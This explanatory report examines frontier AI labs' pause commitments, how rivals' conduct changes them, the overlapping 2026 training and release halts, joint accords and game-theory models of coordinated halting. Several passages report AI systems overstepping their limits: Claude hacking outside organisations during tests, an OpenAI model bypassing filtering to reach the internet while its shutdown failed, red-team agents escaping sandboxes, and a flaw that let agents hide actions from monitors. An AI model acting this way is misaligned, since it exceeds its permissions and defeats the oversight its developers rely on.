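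Appendix A does not list a rival's halt among its conditions, but a halt could indirectly affect whether those conditions are met. If Anthropic's only close rival stopped training for long enough to fall behind, Anthropic might be clearly in the lead and have a new duty to delay.

Anthropic may also halt when none of the scenarios applies, as it made clear in version 3.1. In the current version it goes slightly further, saying that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the appendix does not cover. It used this discretion at the end of November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic had also said in June that it would pause if other developers did, but it left that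 promise out of the version it issued in July.

### When a careless rival lowers the standard

Anthropic's policy also describes how the company may go ahead when the risk is high, by arguing that its own systems add relatively little to the risk that other developers' systems pose anyway. Anthropic calls this argument a marginal risk analysis.

If Anthropic concludes that systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and uses this as part of its case for continuing, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' in its Risk Report. It must also say how this affected its decision, describe the benefits of continuing, and list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk, meaning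 the risk that Anthropic's own systems add, plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report too.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has an equivalent provision in a short section. If another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in the same area of capability. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

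OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the provision, mentions only a rival that "releases" a high-risk system. The framework itself also covers a system that a rival has developed but not released. Fortune (2025) reported at the time that the provision had drawn criticism. The provision still seems to be in force, because OpenAI linked to the April 2025 version when it classified Astra in September and has apparently not published a replacement since.

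Some of the conditions restrict OpenAI more than others. An adjustment applies to only one area, so a rival's recklessness in biology would not justify weaker protection against cyberattacks. OpenAI must also announce any adjustment, so outsiders should find out. But the test of overall risk becomes easier to pass as the rival's conduct gets worse, because a second model with slightly better protection adds less harm if anyone can already get dangerous help from the rival's model. OpenAI must also stay more protective than the rival, but this minimum falls whenever the rival weakens its safeguards.

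The provision could also shorten a halt, because a careless rival's actions might let OpenAI lower the standard that a Critical model must meet before development resumes. The framework has no rule for restoring the original safeguards if the rival later becomes more careful or withdraws its model.

When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The framework requires a public announcement only for a formal adjustment, so a rival's release could influence an ordinary decision about a model without OpenAI having to say so.

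OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both require more explanation than usual when the company goes ahead because of a rival. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards better than the careless rival's, and its leadership would decide as usual. Anthropic's policy sets no such minimum for a marginal risk decision, but it requires consent from two bodies outside the company's management.

These provisions affect only the companies' voluntary standards. OpenAI covers its legal duties separately, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and a rival's carelessness would not release it from those duties. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond its policy.

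### What counts as extra danger

Rivals can also affect a promise through how its threshold is defined. A threshold usually describes how much a model adds to what people could do without it, so whether a model reaches the threshold depends on what the comparison includes, such as rivals' models.

OpenAI mainly judges its models against fixed baselines from past years. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. The thresholds for AI self-improvement use OpenAI's own pace of work in 2024 as the baseline. A rival's release cannot change either baseline, so it cannot lower an OpenAI model's classification from High. It can only affect the safeguards that OpenAI then requires. For new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic similarly gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an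 example of the right comparison.

Other companies, in the frameworks they published in 2025, measure risk against a baseline that moves with what is already available. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to currently available tools and information, including models whose weights anyone can download. Amazon's threshold for biological and other weapons of mass destruction refers to material help beyond publicly available research and existing tools. Meta's most serious category is for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome. Under definitions like these, a model that would have crossed the threshold last year might not cross it now if a rival has since released something equally useful to an attacker. The company would not have to invoke an exception or announce that it had lowered its standards.

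A moving baseline is reasonable in one respect, since withholding help that people can get elsewhere prevents little harm. But several companies can use one another's models as the baseline. Each release may then add only a little danger compared with the one before it, even if the total increase over a few years is large.

Google DeepMind's commitments depend on its rivals in a broader and vaguer way. In the 2025 text of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company said that some mitigations lose much of their value to society unless all developers of similarly capable systems apply them. It therefore presented these mitigations as recommendations for the whole industry, and added that its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. It did not specify how many others must do so, what evidence it would need, or whether it would announce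 a decision not to follow a protocol. Outsiders would have trouble predicting whether this wording would make Google DeepMind stricter or more lenient. OpenAI's adjustment clause explicitly permits more, but it gives outsiders more to check.

xAI's numerical limit for restricted questions about biology and chemistry applies only to its own model's answers, so rivals' actions don't change it. The Seoul commitments of 2024 also make no exception for a signatory whose rivals break theirs.

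| Provision | What rivals do | Effect on the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: in the lead | Have no highly capable model coming soon | Stricter: delay until risk is contained |
| Anthropic: strong safety measures | All close rivals can show that risk is contained | Stricter: match them or delay |
| Anthropic: general upleveling | One rival has a better, affordable safeguard | Stricter: try to match it, with no required delay |
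| Anthropic: marginal risk | Already impose a high level of risk | Looser: may go ahead with approval from board and trust |
| OpenAI: adjustment clause | Build a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Looser: may reduce safeguards, on conditions |
| Google DeepMind: wide adoption | Adopt similar protocols, or fail to | Could go either way |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Meta: thresholds based on existing tools | Release equally helpful tools | Looser: a model may no longer cross the threshold |
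| OpenAI: thresholds based on 2021 or 2024 | Anything | None |
| xAI: limit on restricted answers | Anything | None |

Only Anthropic has written down duties that become stricter when rivals are careful, and only two of its three scenarios can require a delay. Provisions that relax a developer's commitments are easier to trigger. One careless developer can be enough to trigger OpenAI's clause, whereas Anthropic's duty to match careful rivals applies only if all of them are careful.

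### The dispute over the dropped promise

Anthropic presents its February change as a response to a collective action problem, in which no party can achieve the result they all want by acting alone. The total risk from AI depends on every developer. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while the rest carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as telling Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

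Anthropic also gave more practical reasons in February. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence clear enough to persuade other companies and governments to act. In biology, the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial did not resolve the question, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished. The US federal government had also moved slowly on AI safety and prioritized competitiveness and growth.

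A single company might also be unable to provide the highest levels of protection. RAND has judged that its fifth and highest security level, meant to withstand the most capable state hackers, is not currently achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic considered defining its future safeguards in a way that made compliance easy, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

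These reasons explain why Anthropic expected the old promise to be hard to keep, but they do not justify continuing development when it cannot meet the safeguards, because the old policy required a pause in that situation. The justification also depends on Anthropic's claim that its pause would leave the world less safe. Anthropic offered this claim as a forecast. It acknowledged in the policy that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", though it considered that situation likely enough to prepare for.

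The main objection is that other people had relied on the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published in April 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to choose between keeping the promise and breaking it, but he still considered the change a breach. He argued that withdrawing a promise does harm even if making it was a mistake, and that the harm here included making future agreements harder, among developers and between developers and governments. Other companies had little reason to commit to stopping if Anthropic could not.

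Mowshowitz summarised Anthropic's new position as no longer promising to hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. That is broadly accurate where Appendix A does not apply, but it omits the extra approvals and explanations that a marginal risk decision requires. These give employees, trustees and reviewers something to object to, but do not assure rivals that Anthropic will stop.

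Holden Karnofsky, who had promoted if-then commitments in 2024 and now supported Anthropic's change, took the opposite view. According to Mowshowitz, he thinks relying on specific commitments was a mistake and prefers public goals that a company aspires to meet. He was not at Anthropic when it made the original promise. His argument is about which kind of policy works better and does not address whether the company owed anything to employees, customers or officials who had acted on the old one.

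Anthropic can also point out that it always described the policy as a living document and had warned in the old footnote that rivals' conduct might lower its requirements. This weakens the charge of a broken promise but does not refute it. The footnote made an exception for a dangerous rival and left the general duty to pause in place for other cases. In version 3.0, the duty to delay instead applies only in the listed scenarios.

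The dispute resumed in October 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz recounts an exchange between Dario Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. Calvin complained, among other things, that Anthropic had abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop, and he objected to its comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered with sacrifices the company had made, such as delaying its Mythos model, filtering biological content aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agreed that these were sacrifices, though he thought that other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them. These decisions are some evidence that Anthropic will hold back without a binding promise. However, they are less useful than a stated condition to a rival deciding whether to halt, because they do not show what Anthropic would do next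 time.

Calvin's complaint about second place bears on the collective action argument, which assumes that a developer loses its influence if it falls behind. Amodei weakened that assumption in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he wrote that a company can draw others towards better practices more strongly when it leads, but can still do so to some extent when it does not. He also accepted that being ahead accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz focused on the concession about influence in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If influence declines gradually, a short halt reduces it much less than the policy's reasoning suggests. A long halt could still reduce it a great deal, and neither writer measures how quickly developers lose influence.

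Amodei still thinks stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, but he now wants the field to slow down and has proposed legislation to pace it. OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reported that OpenAI, at the start of December, called on leading developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each new capability threshold, so that careful companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage. Developers would first have to show that people can monitor a system's behaviour well enough. These shared thresholds would remove much of the reason for OpenAI's adjustment clause, but the company has not said it would drop the clause.

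## Have several developers halted together in 2026?

On the public record, the halts by frontier AI developers in 2026 overlapped but were not joint. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each held back a model or stopped some training for safety reasons that year, and all three had a halt in force on 30 September. Each company gave its own reasons and decided for itself when to resume. In the same months, their leaders and employees signed several joint texts that called for a slower pace or better controls but did not oblige anyone to halt.

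The main voluntary halts, apart from OpenAI's August restrictions on Astra, were these:

| Halt | Kind | Length | Condition for resuming | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview, April | Release hold | Still in force on 30 September | None reported | Sales of other Claude models |
| Anthropic: riskier reinforcement learning, after July incidents | Training pause | Several weeks, longer for some environments | Manual review or better monitoring | Sales of existing models |
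| OpenAI: frontier reinforcement learning, 20 September | Training pause | 11 days | Confidence in additional safeguards | Release of GPT-6.1 Sol |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Release hold | No end date reported | Meeting OpenAI's own safety standard | Release of GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Google: Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September | Release hold | No end date at the announcement | Google's judgement that the model is robust | Sales of existing Gemini models |
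| Anthropic: next frontier model, November | Training pause | At least six weeks | Satisfactory progress on safety and security | Smaller research projects |
| Anthropic: some advanced models, announced 30 November | Release hold | No end date reported | Meeting Anthropic's standards for more capable models | Sales of Claude Fable 5.2 |

### Anthropic's halts between April and August

In April Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release. gentic.news' *Anthropic Delays Mythos Preview, Offers Early Access to Defenders* reported that Amodei offered it first to "defenders", people who look for weaknesses before attackers can use them. Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reported that only a small number of trusted organisations could use Mythos Preview at the end of September. Anthropic kept selling other models, except during a brief suspension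 that the US government imposed in June.

Anthropic's summer pause followed accidents. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, the company disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It stopped external cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its internal ones. For several weeks it also stopped training those models in its riskier reinforcement learning environments, simulated settings where a model practises tasks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated systems where models run. Most of the training had resumed by 1 September, but some environments remained closed until staff had reviewed them by hand or updated the monitoring.

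Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. This is the most concrete restart condition in the record, although it applied to staff rather than to a model.

Anthropic disclosed its training pause only at the start of September. Axios reported that in mid-August the company was still denying any need to slow down. The pause probably overlapped with OpenAI's two-week one, but to outsiders only OpenAI appeared to have stopped. A halt cannot reassure a competitor or encourage it to wait if nobody outside the company knows about it.

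### Three halts in ten days

OpenAI's second training pause began with a single run on 20 September, in which an internal model was trying to identify a person mentioned on a blog. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reported that the model questioned an outside chatbot, which its task did not allow, by exploiting weak filtering in the service that looks up internet addresses. Monitoring software flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff took about another two and a half hours to stop the run.

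OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning on its frontier models and stopped running them internally. It promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Associated Press, 2026). To test its defences, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, using code and hints from researchers. OpenAI acknowledged that the agents had escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, but said it had found no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

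OpenAI repaired the flaws and blocked the original route in two independent ways, either of which would have been enough. It resumed on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. Models in training now use stored copies of web pages. OpenAI considered the protections sufficient but admitted that future models might find other gaps.

The pause did not stop product launches. In little more than a week, OpenAI stopped training, released GPT-6.1 Sol and withheld its sister model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) lists Sol among the models released in the last days of September. OpenAI held back Astra on 28 September because the model had become more persistent at completing tasks and the company had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour.

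Google limited Gemini 4 Argon for a different reason, to keep hackers from misusing it. On 30 September it withheld the model from the public and gave access to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts. These testers had already used Argon to find a flaw that exposed patients' personal information in software used by hospitals around the world. Google also gave the US government early access. It planned to collect the testers' feedback and, once convinced the model was robust enough, open it to subscribers of its most expensive AI plan.

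### Anthropic's steps of 30 November

Anthropic's autumn measures went further than its earlier ones, and no accident forced them. Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said the aim was to meet a higher safety standard. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

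It also postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards for more capable systems, and limited the internal use of one model while testing continued. Smaller research projects went on. Anthropic waits 14 days before letting a new model help build its successors, which gives researchers time to examine the model first. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* described this wait as an experiment. It is less than a quarter as long as the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone at first.

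Mathur described in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* how the company was using the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders. It had set up restricted computing clusters to make the weights of its most sensitive models harder to steal, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Before using major algorithmic advances in training, it would also check whether they made a model less safe or harder to monitor.

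These measure effort. An outsider cannot tell from them how much more secure or better aligned the next model has to be before pretraining starts, and Anthropic will judge that itself.

### What the developers signed and endorsed

The first joint text of the year, the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July, came from employees. More than 1,200 people at frontier companies signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask for a pause. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that no tools for slowing down together exist yet.

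The signatories disagreed in their published comments about what should follow, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies within hours.

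On 12 September, four chief executives publicly backed a slowdown. Amodei published an essay in the morning arguing that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Elon Musk, who runs xAI's successor SpaceXAI and had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, agreed within about an hour. Sam Altman of OpenAI followed at 12:30, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in the evening. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) called their agreement a possible turning point but noted that the four still had to agree on what "slow" meant.

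Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind. He said that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face break-in had persuaded him that a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He argued that with current models, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment research.

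The four men committed to very different things. Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators (outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access) whatever its rivals did. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Altman said OpenAI would do the same and did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Musk and Hassabis endorsed the direction, though Hassabis added that the details needed working through. None of the four promised to stop a model, and Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. Altman also said it does not mean stopping.

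The next joint text proposed more limited measures than Amodei's essay had. On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. Under the accord, frontier developers should monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor and have a board committee oversee all of this work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

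None of the accord's reported terms requires a halt. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) pointed out that the accord has no penalties or means of enforcement and leaves open who picks the auditors. On the same day, Trump promised never to stifle the technology's growth. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) also reported that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had played down the fears of runaway AI that Amodei and Altman were raising. An agreement to halt would have needed support from people who doubted that one was necessary.

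### Were the halts coordinated?

The companies' executives had contact at a White House lunch on 29 September, after OpenAI decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra and before Google announced its limits on Argon. The lunch cannot explain OpenAI's two September halts, because both had already begun. It probably does not explain Google's either, because Google announced its limits only a day later, and by then its testers had used Argon long enough to find the hospital flaw.

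A shared trigger explains more. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists four developers' disclosures that their models had hacked other organisations: OpenAI on 21 July, Anthropic on 30 July, Meta on 5 August and Google on 18 September. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had been its own. But the trigger varied. Google cited misuse by hackers, OpenAI's September pause followed a fresh incident of its own, and Anthropic's November delay followed no such incident. A trigger also did not always lead to a training pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described Anthropic as the second of the leading developers to reveal a training pause, four weeks after Meta had disclosed its own model's break-in.

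Nolan also reported that some people in the industry credited the July letter with the pauses. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, asked on X whether the summer's training pauses were a success for the letter. In the same post, Roon wished that next time the companies would pause before losing control of their agents, which suggests that the incidents were the more immediate cause. The letter may still have made it easier for managers to admit to a pause.

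The halts also did not depend on one another. None of the stated restart conditions mentions a rival. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 while OpenAI's frontier training was at a standstill, and OpenAI resumed training on 1 October although Google had just begun holding back Argon. Amodei's account of the November delay also suggests that the halts were independent. He called six weeks substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay uses up half of a three-month lead, but only if competitors keep working.

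Imitation is harder to rule out. Google's limited release of Argon closely resembled Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview five months earlier, and Altman publicly adopted Amodei's evaluators within days. A company may copy how a rival holds back a model without making its own decision to hold back depend on the rival's.

Outsiders examined some of the halts but did not control them. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) noted that they had not verified the repairs. OpenAI had already resumed training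 three weeks earlier. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent testing, but the company had reserved the decision to widen access for itself.

The companies' own words are perhaps the best evidence that no joint mechanism lay behind the summer pauses. When Anthropic disclosed its pause in September, it called for the industry to adopt a lawful, verifiable way to coordinate its pace as soon as possible. A company already in such an arrangement would have little reason to ask for one. In Nolan's article, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the pauses but described them as "ad hoc decisions to slow down" and asked for predictable pacing that others can verify.

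OpenAI and Anthropic did act jointly on a narrower matter. On 5 December they announced in a shared statement that their researchers, working separately with unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to publish and when. Both companies restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

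Unlike the halts, this act involved a common discovery, an agreed public text and an outside party that both companies consulted. But it restricts information and certain uses, and does not stop the training or release of any model. The two companies argued, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries. Keeping a finding secret is easier to agree on than a halt, because neither company gives up a product or falls behind the other.

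AI companies were also negotiating with the US government that week about coordinated control of the technology, according to ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*. A joint arrangement may therefore be in preparation, and the companies could have private understandings. Rival developers issued two texts together as companies that autumn, the accord and the cryptography statement, and neither contains a promise to halt.

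### What the halts cost

Sceptics point first to the stock market. When OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their summer pauses, both were reportedly preparing share listings that would value them at a trillion dollars or more. Nolan observed that they seemed to be competing to look the most attentive to safety without losing customers. Anthropic listed on 19 November, raising $81 billion. Its shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day it announced its training delay. One day's trading is not enough to show that investors were rewarding the delay, but the announcement evidently did not frighten them.

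OpenAI fits this explanation less well. Altman said in an interview released on 12 September that the company would not list its shares in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do that work better as a private company. A company that halted mainly to impress investors would have had less reason to postpone selling them shares.

New products also kept arriving. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before it disclosed that it was holding back other advanced models. Delaying pretraining does not affect customers at first, because a model that had started training in November would not have been ready to sell for some time. The halts affected research and future products but left the companies' current business largely unchanged.

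Others suspect that the calls for a slowdown serve established companies. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that otherwise their campaign would prove to be a bid to shape regulation in their favour. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the White House accord asks for less than its signatories had publicly demanded, and that turning it into law would burden smaller competitors that lack the staff to comply. This objection is stronger against the accord than against the halts, because an 11-day stop in training does not burden smaller rivals and gives them a little time to catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic met Sacks's test by slowing down voluntarily, though they chose what to stop and for how long.

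The companies describe the burden as real but have published few figures on it. Altman wrote that safety cases and monitoring have "significant costs" and that progress should be slower than it could be. Eadicicco reported that Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models inside and outside the company. The clearest measurable effects are the weeks of lost training and the staff taken off other work, but nobody outside the companies can say how much either has slowed the next model.

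It is also unclear from the halts whether the companies would accept a longer one if their rivals joined. In November, Amodei gave three reasons for opposing a pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Such a pause would address only the first objection, and Mowshowitz suspects that Amodei would still oppose it.

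## What happens when each promise depends on the others?

If every developer will halt only once the rest have halted, they could all stop and stay stopped, or they could all carry on, and either way each would be keeping its promise. The outcome depends largely on whether any developer will go first and how much each expects to lose by halting alone.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI said in June 2026

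Anthropic came closest to a promise of this kind on 4 June 2026. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, the head of the company's research institute, argued that AI systems might soon be able to design their own successors and that the world should have the option of slowing down. The institute would help build systems for verifying that developers everywhere had slowed or stopped. If such systems existed, Anthropic wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

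This is a forecast of what Anthropic would do, not a commitment, and it allows the company to slow down instead of pausing. Clark and Favaro added that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded developers in several countries to stop on the same terms. Those terms would have to cover what starts the pause, what ends it and who adjudicates, all of which they left open. They wrote that one developer could pause immediately, but that this would accomplish much less because it would change the front-runner without giving the public and governments a chance to deliberate.

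OpenAI had taken a different position the day before in its blueprint for US law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The blueprint argued that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group", and that democratic governments must set the rules. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026) presented the two companies as disagreeing about who should act.

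OpenAI's blueprint would not give any official the power to order a halt. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, but could not block a release. If the center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

On 8 June OpenAI moved somewhat closer to Anthropic. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, called for an international organisation to make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". The campaign group ControlAI objected that neither company had called for a slowdown. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* described Anthropic's language as deliberately vague and took it as a sign that companies would not lead a pause. The objection is a fair reading of the texts,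 since both companies asked for the ability to slow down later. But Anthropic's statement did give rivals some idea of what might persuade it to stop.

Others doubted that the condition would ever be met. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, thought a coordinated pause was unlikely while three of the main developers had upcoming stock market listings. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called the proposal an extremely complex form of arms control. By November, Amodei was calling a pause infeasible and undesirable and arguing for a slower pace. Anthropic therefore now seems more likely to slow down alongside its rivals than to stop with them.

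### Two developers

An example with invented numbers illustrates why two developers who both want a joint halt may still fail to halt. Each has a powerful new model, and both must decide at the same time whether to halt or release their models. Each number is the value a developer places on an outcome, taking safety, money and everything else into account.

| | Rival halts | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
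| Developer halts | 4 | 0 |
| Developer releases | 3 | 2 |

Each developer does best if both halt. But a developer that halts when its rival does not gets 0 instead of the 2 it would have got by releasing.

Let *p* be the probability that the rival halts. Halting is then worth 4*p* on average, and releasing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Halting is the better choice only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which requires *p* to be above 2/3. A developer that is 60% confident that its rival will halt expects 2.4 from halting and 2.6 from releasing, so it releases. If its rival reasons the same way, both release and get 2, although both would have preferred to halt together. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each player would cooperate if it were sure enough that the other would too.

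Now suppose that releasing while the rival halts is worth 5 instead of 3. Releasing is then better whether the rival halts (5 against 4) or releases (2 against 0). This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust no longer helps, because even a developer that is certain its rival will halt does better by releasing.

Which game better describes AI depends on what a developer expects to gain by continuing while its rival pauses. The expected gain is small if the developer fears that its own model could cause a disaster, but large if it expects to take a lasting lead. In its June report, Anthropic called the incentive to defect quietly "enormous" because whoever continued could inherit the lead.

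Anthropic's argument for dropping its old promise to pause is about the value of halting alone (the 0). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported in February that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone unless regulators were involved.

Developers also cannot see each other's payoffs. A developer that would halt if its rival did may suspect that the rival would rather release its model even if the first developer halted, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and may release its own model to avoid being left behind.

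Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield examined this kind of problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They identified five factors that make cooperation between AI companies more likely. One is trust, which in the example means a higher *p*. The other four change the payoffs, and in the assurance game a change of one point in any of them lowers the confidence a developer needs from 2/3 to 1/2:

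| Factor | Change in the example |
|---|---|
| More to gain from cooperating together | Both halt: 5 instead of 4 |
| Less to lose from cooperating alone | Halting alone: 1 instead of 0 |
| Less to gain from exploiting a cooperative rival | Releasing while the rival halts: 2 instead of 3 |
| More to lose if nobody cooperates | Both release: 1 instead of 2 |

A company that halts alone loses less if the halt is shorter. A company also gains less from releasing a model during a rival's halt if customers avoid it for doing so. Askell and her co-authors suggested that companies correct mistaken beliefs about one another, work together on shared research problems, open more of their work to oversight and create rewards for meeting safety standards.

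Amodei believes competition itself can provide some of these rewards. In November he described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. After a few had done so, he wrote, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. This is his own recollection, and it concerns practices that help a company hire. A long halt may attract some recruits too, but the company would also lose time against its competitors.

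The 2019 analysis explains which changes would help but not how large they need to be, so it doesn't show whether today's developers are near the point where halting is in their interest. It was also written before AI did much AI research. When models speed up work on their successors, a developer gains more by continuing alone and loses more by stopping alone.

### A race in which safety costs speed

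Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a more gradual choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to its team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

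A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not care who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

When two teams know each other's capability, these rules limit how careful the leader can be. Let *d* be the leader's lead and *s* its level of safety. To overtake, the rival must cut its own safety below *s* − *d*, so it can expect to receive at most *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, it receives *s*(1 − *e*). The rival therefore has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is at most *d*/*e*.

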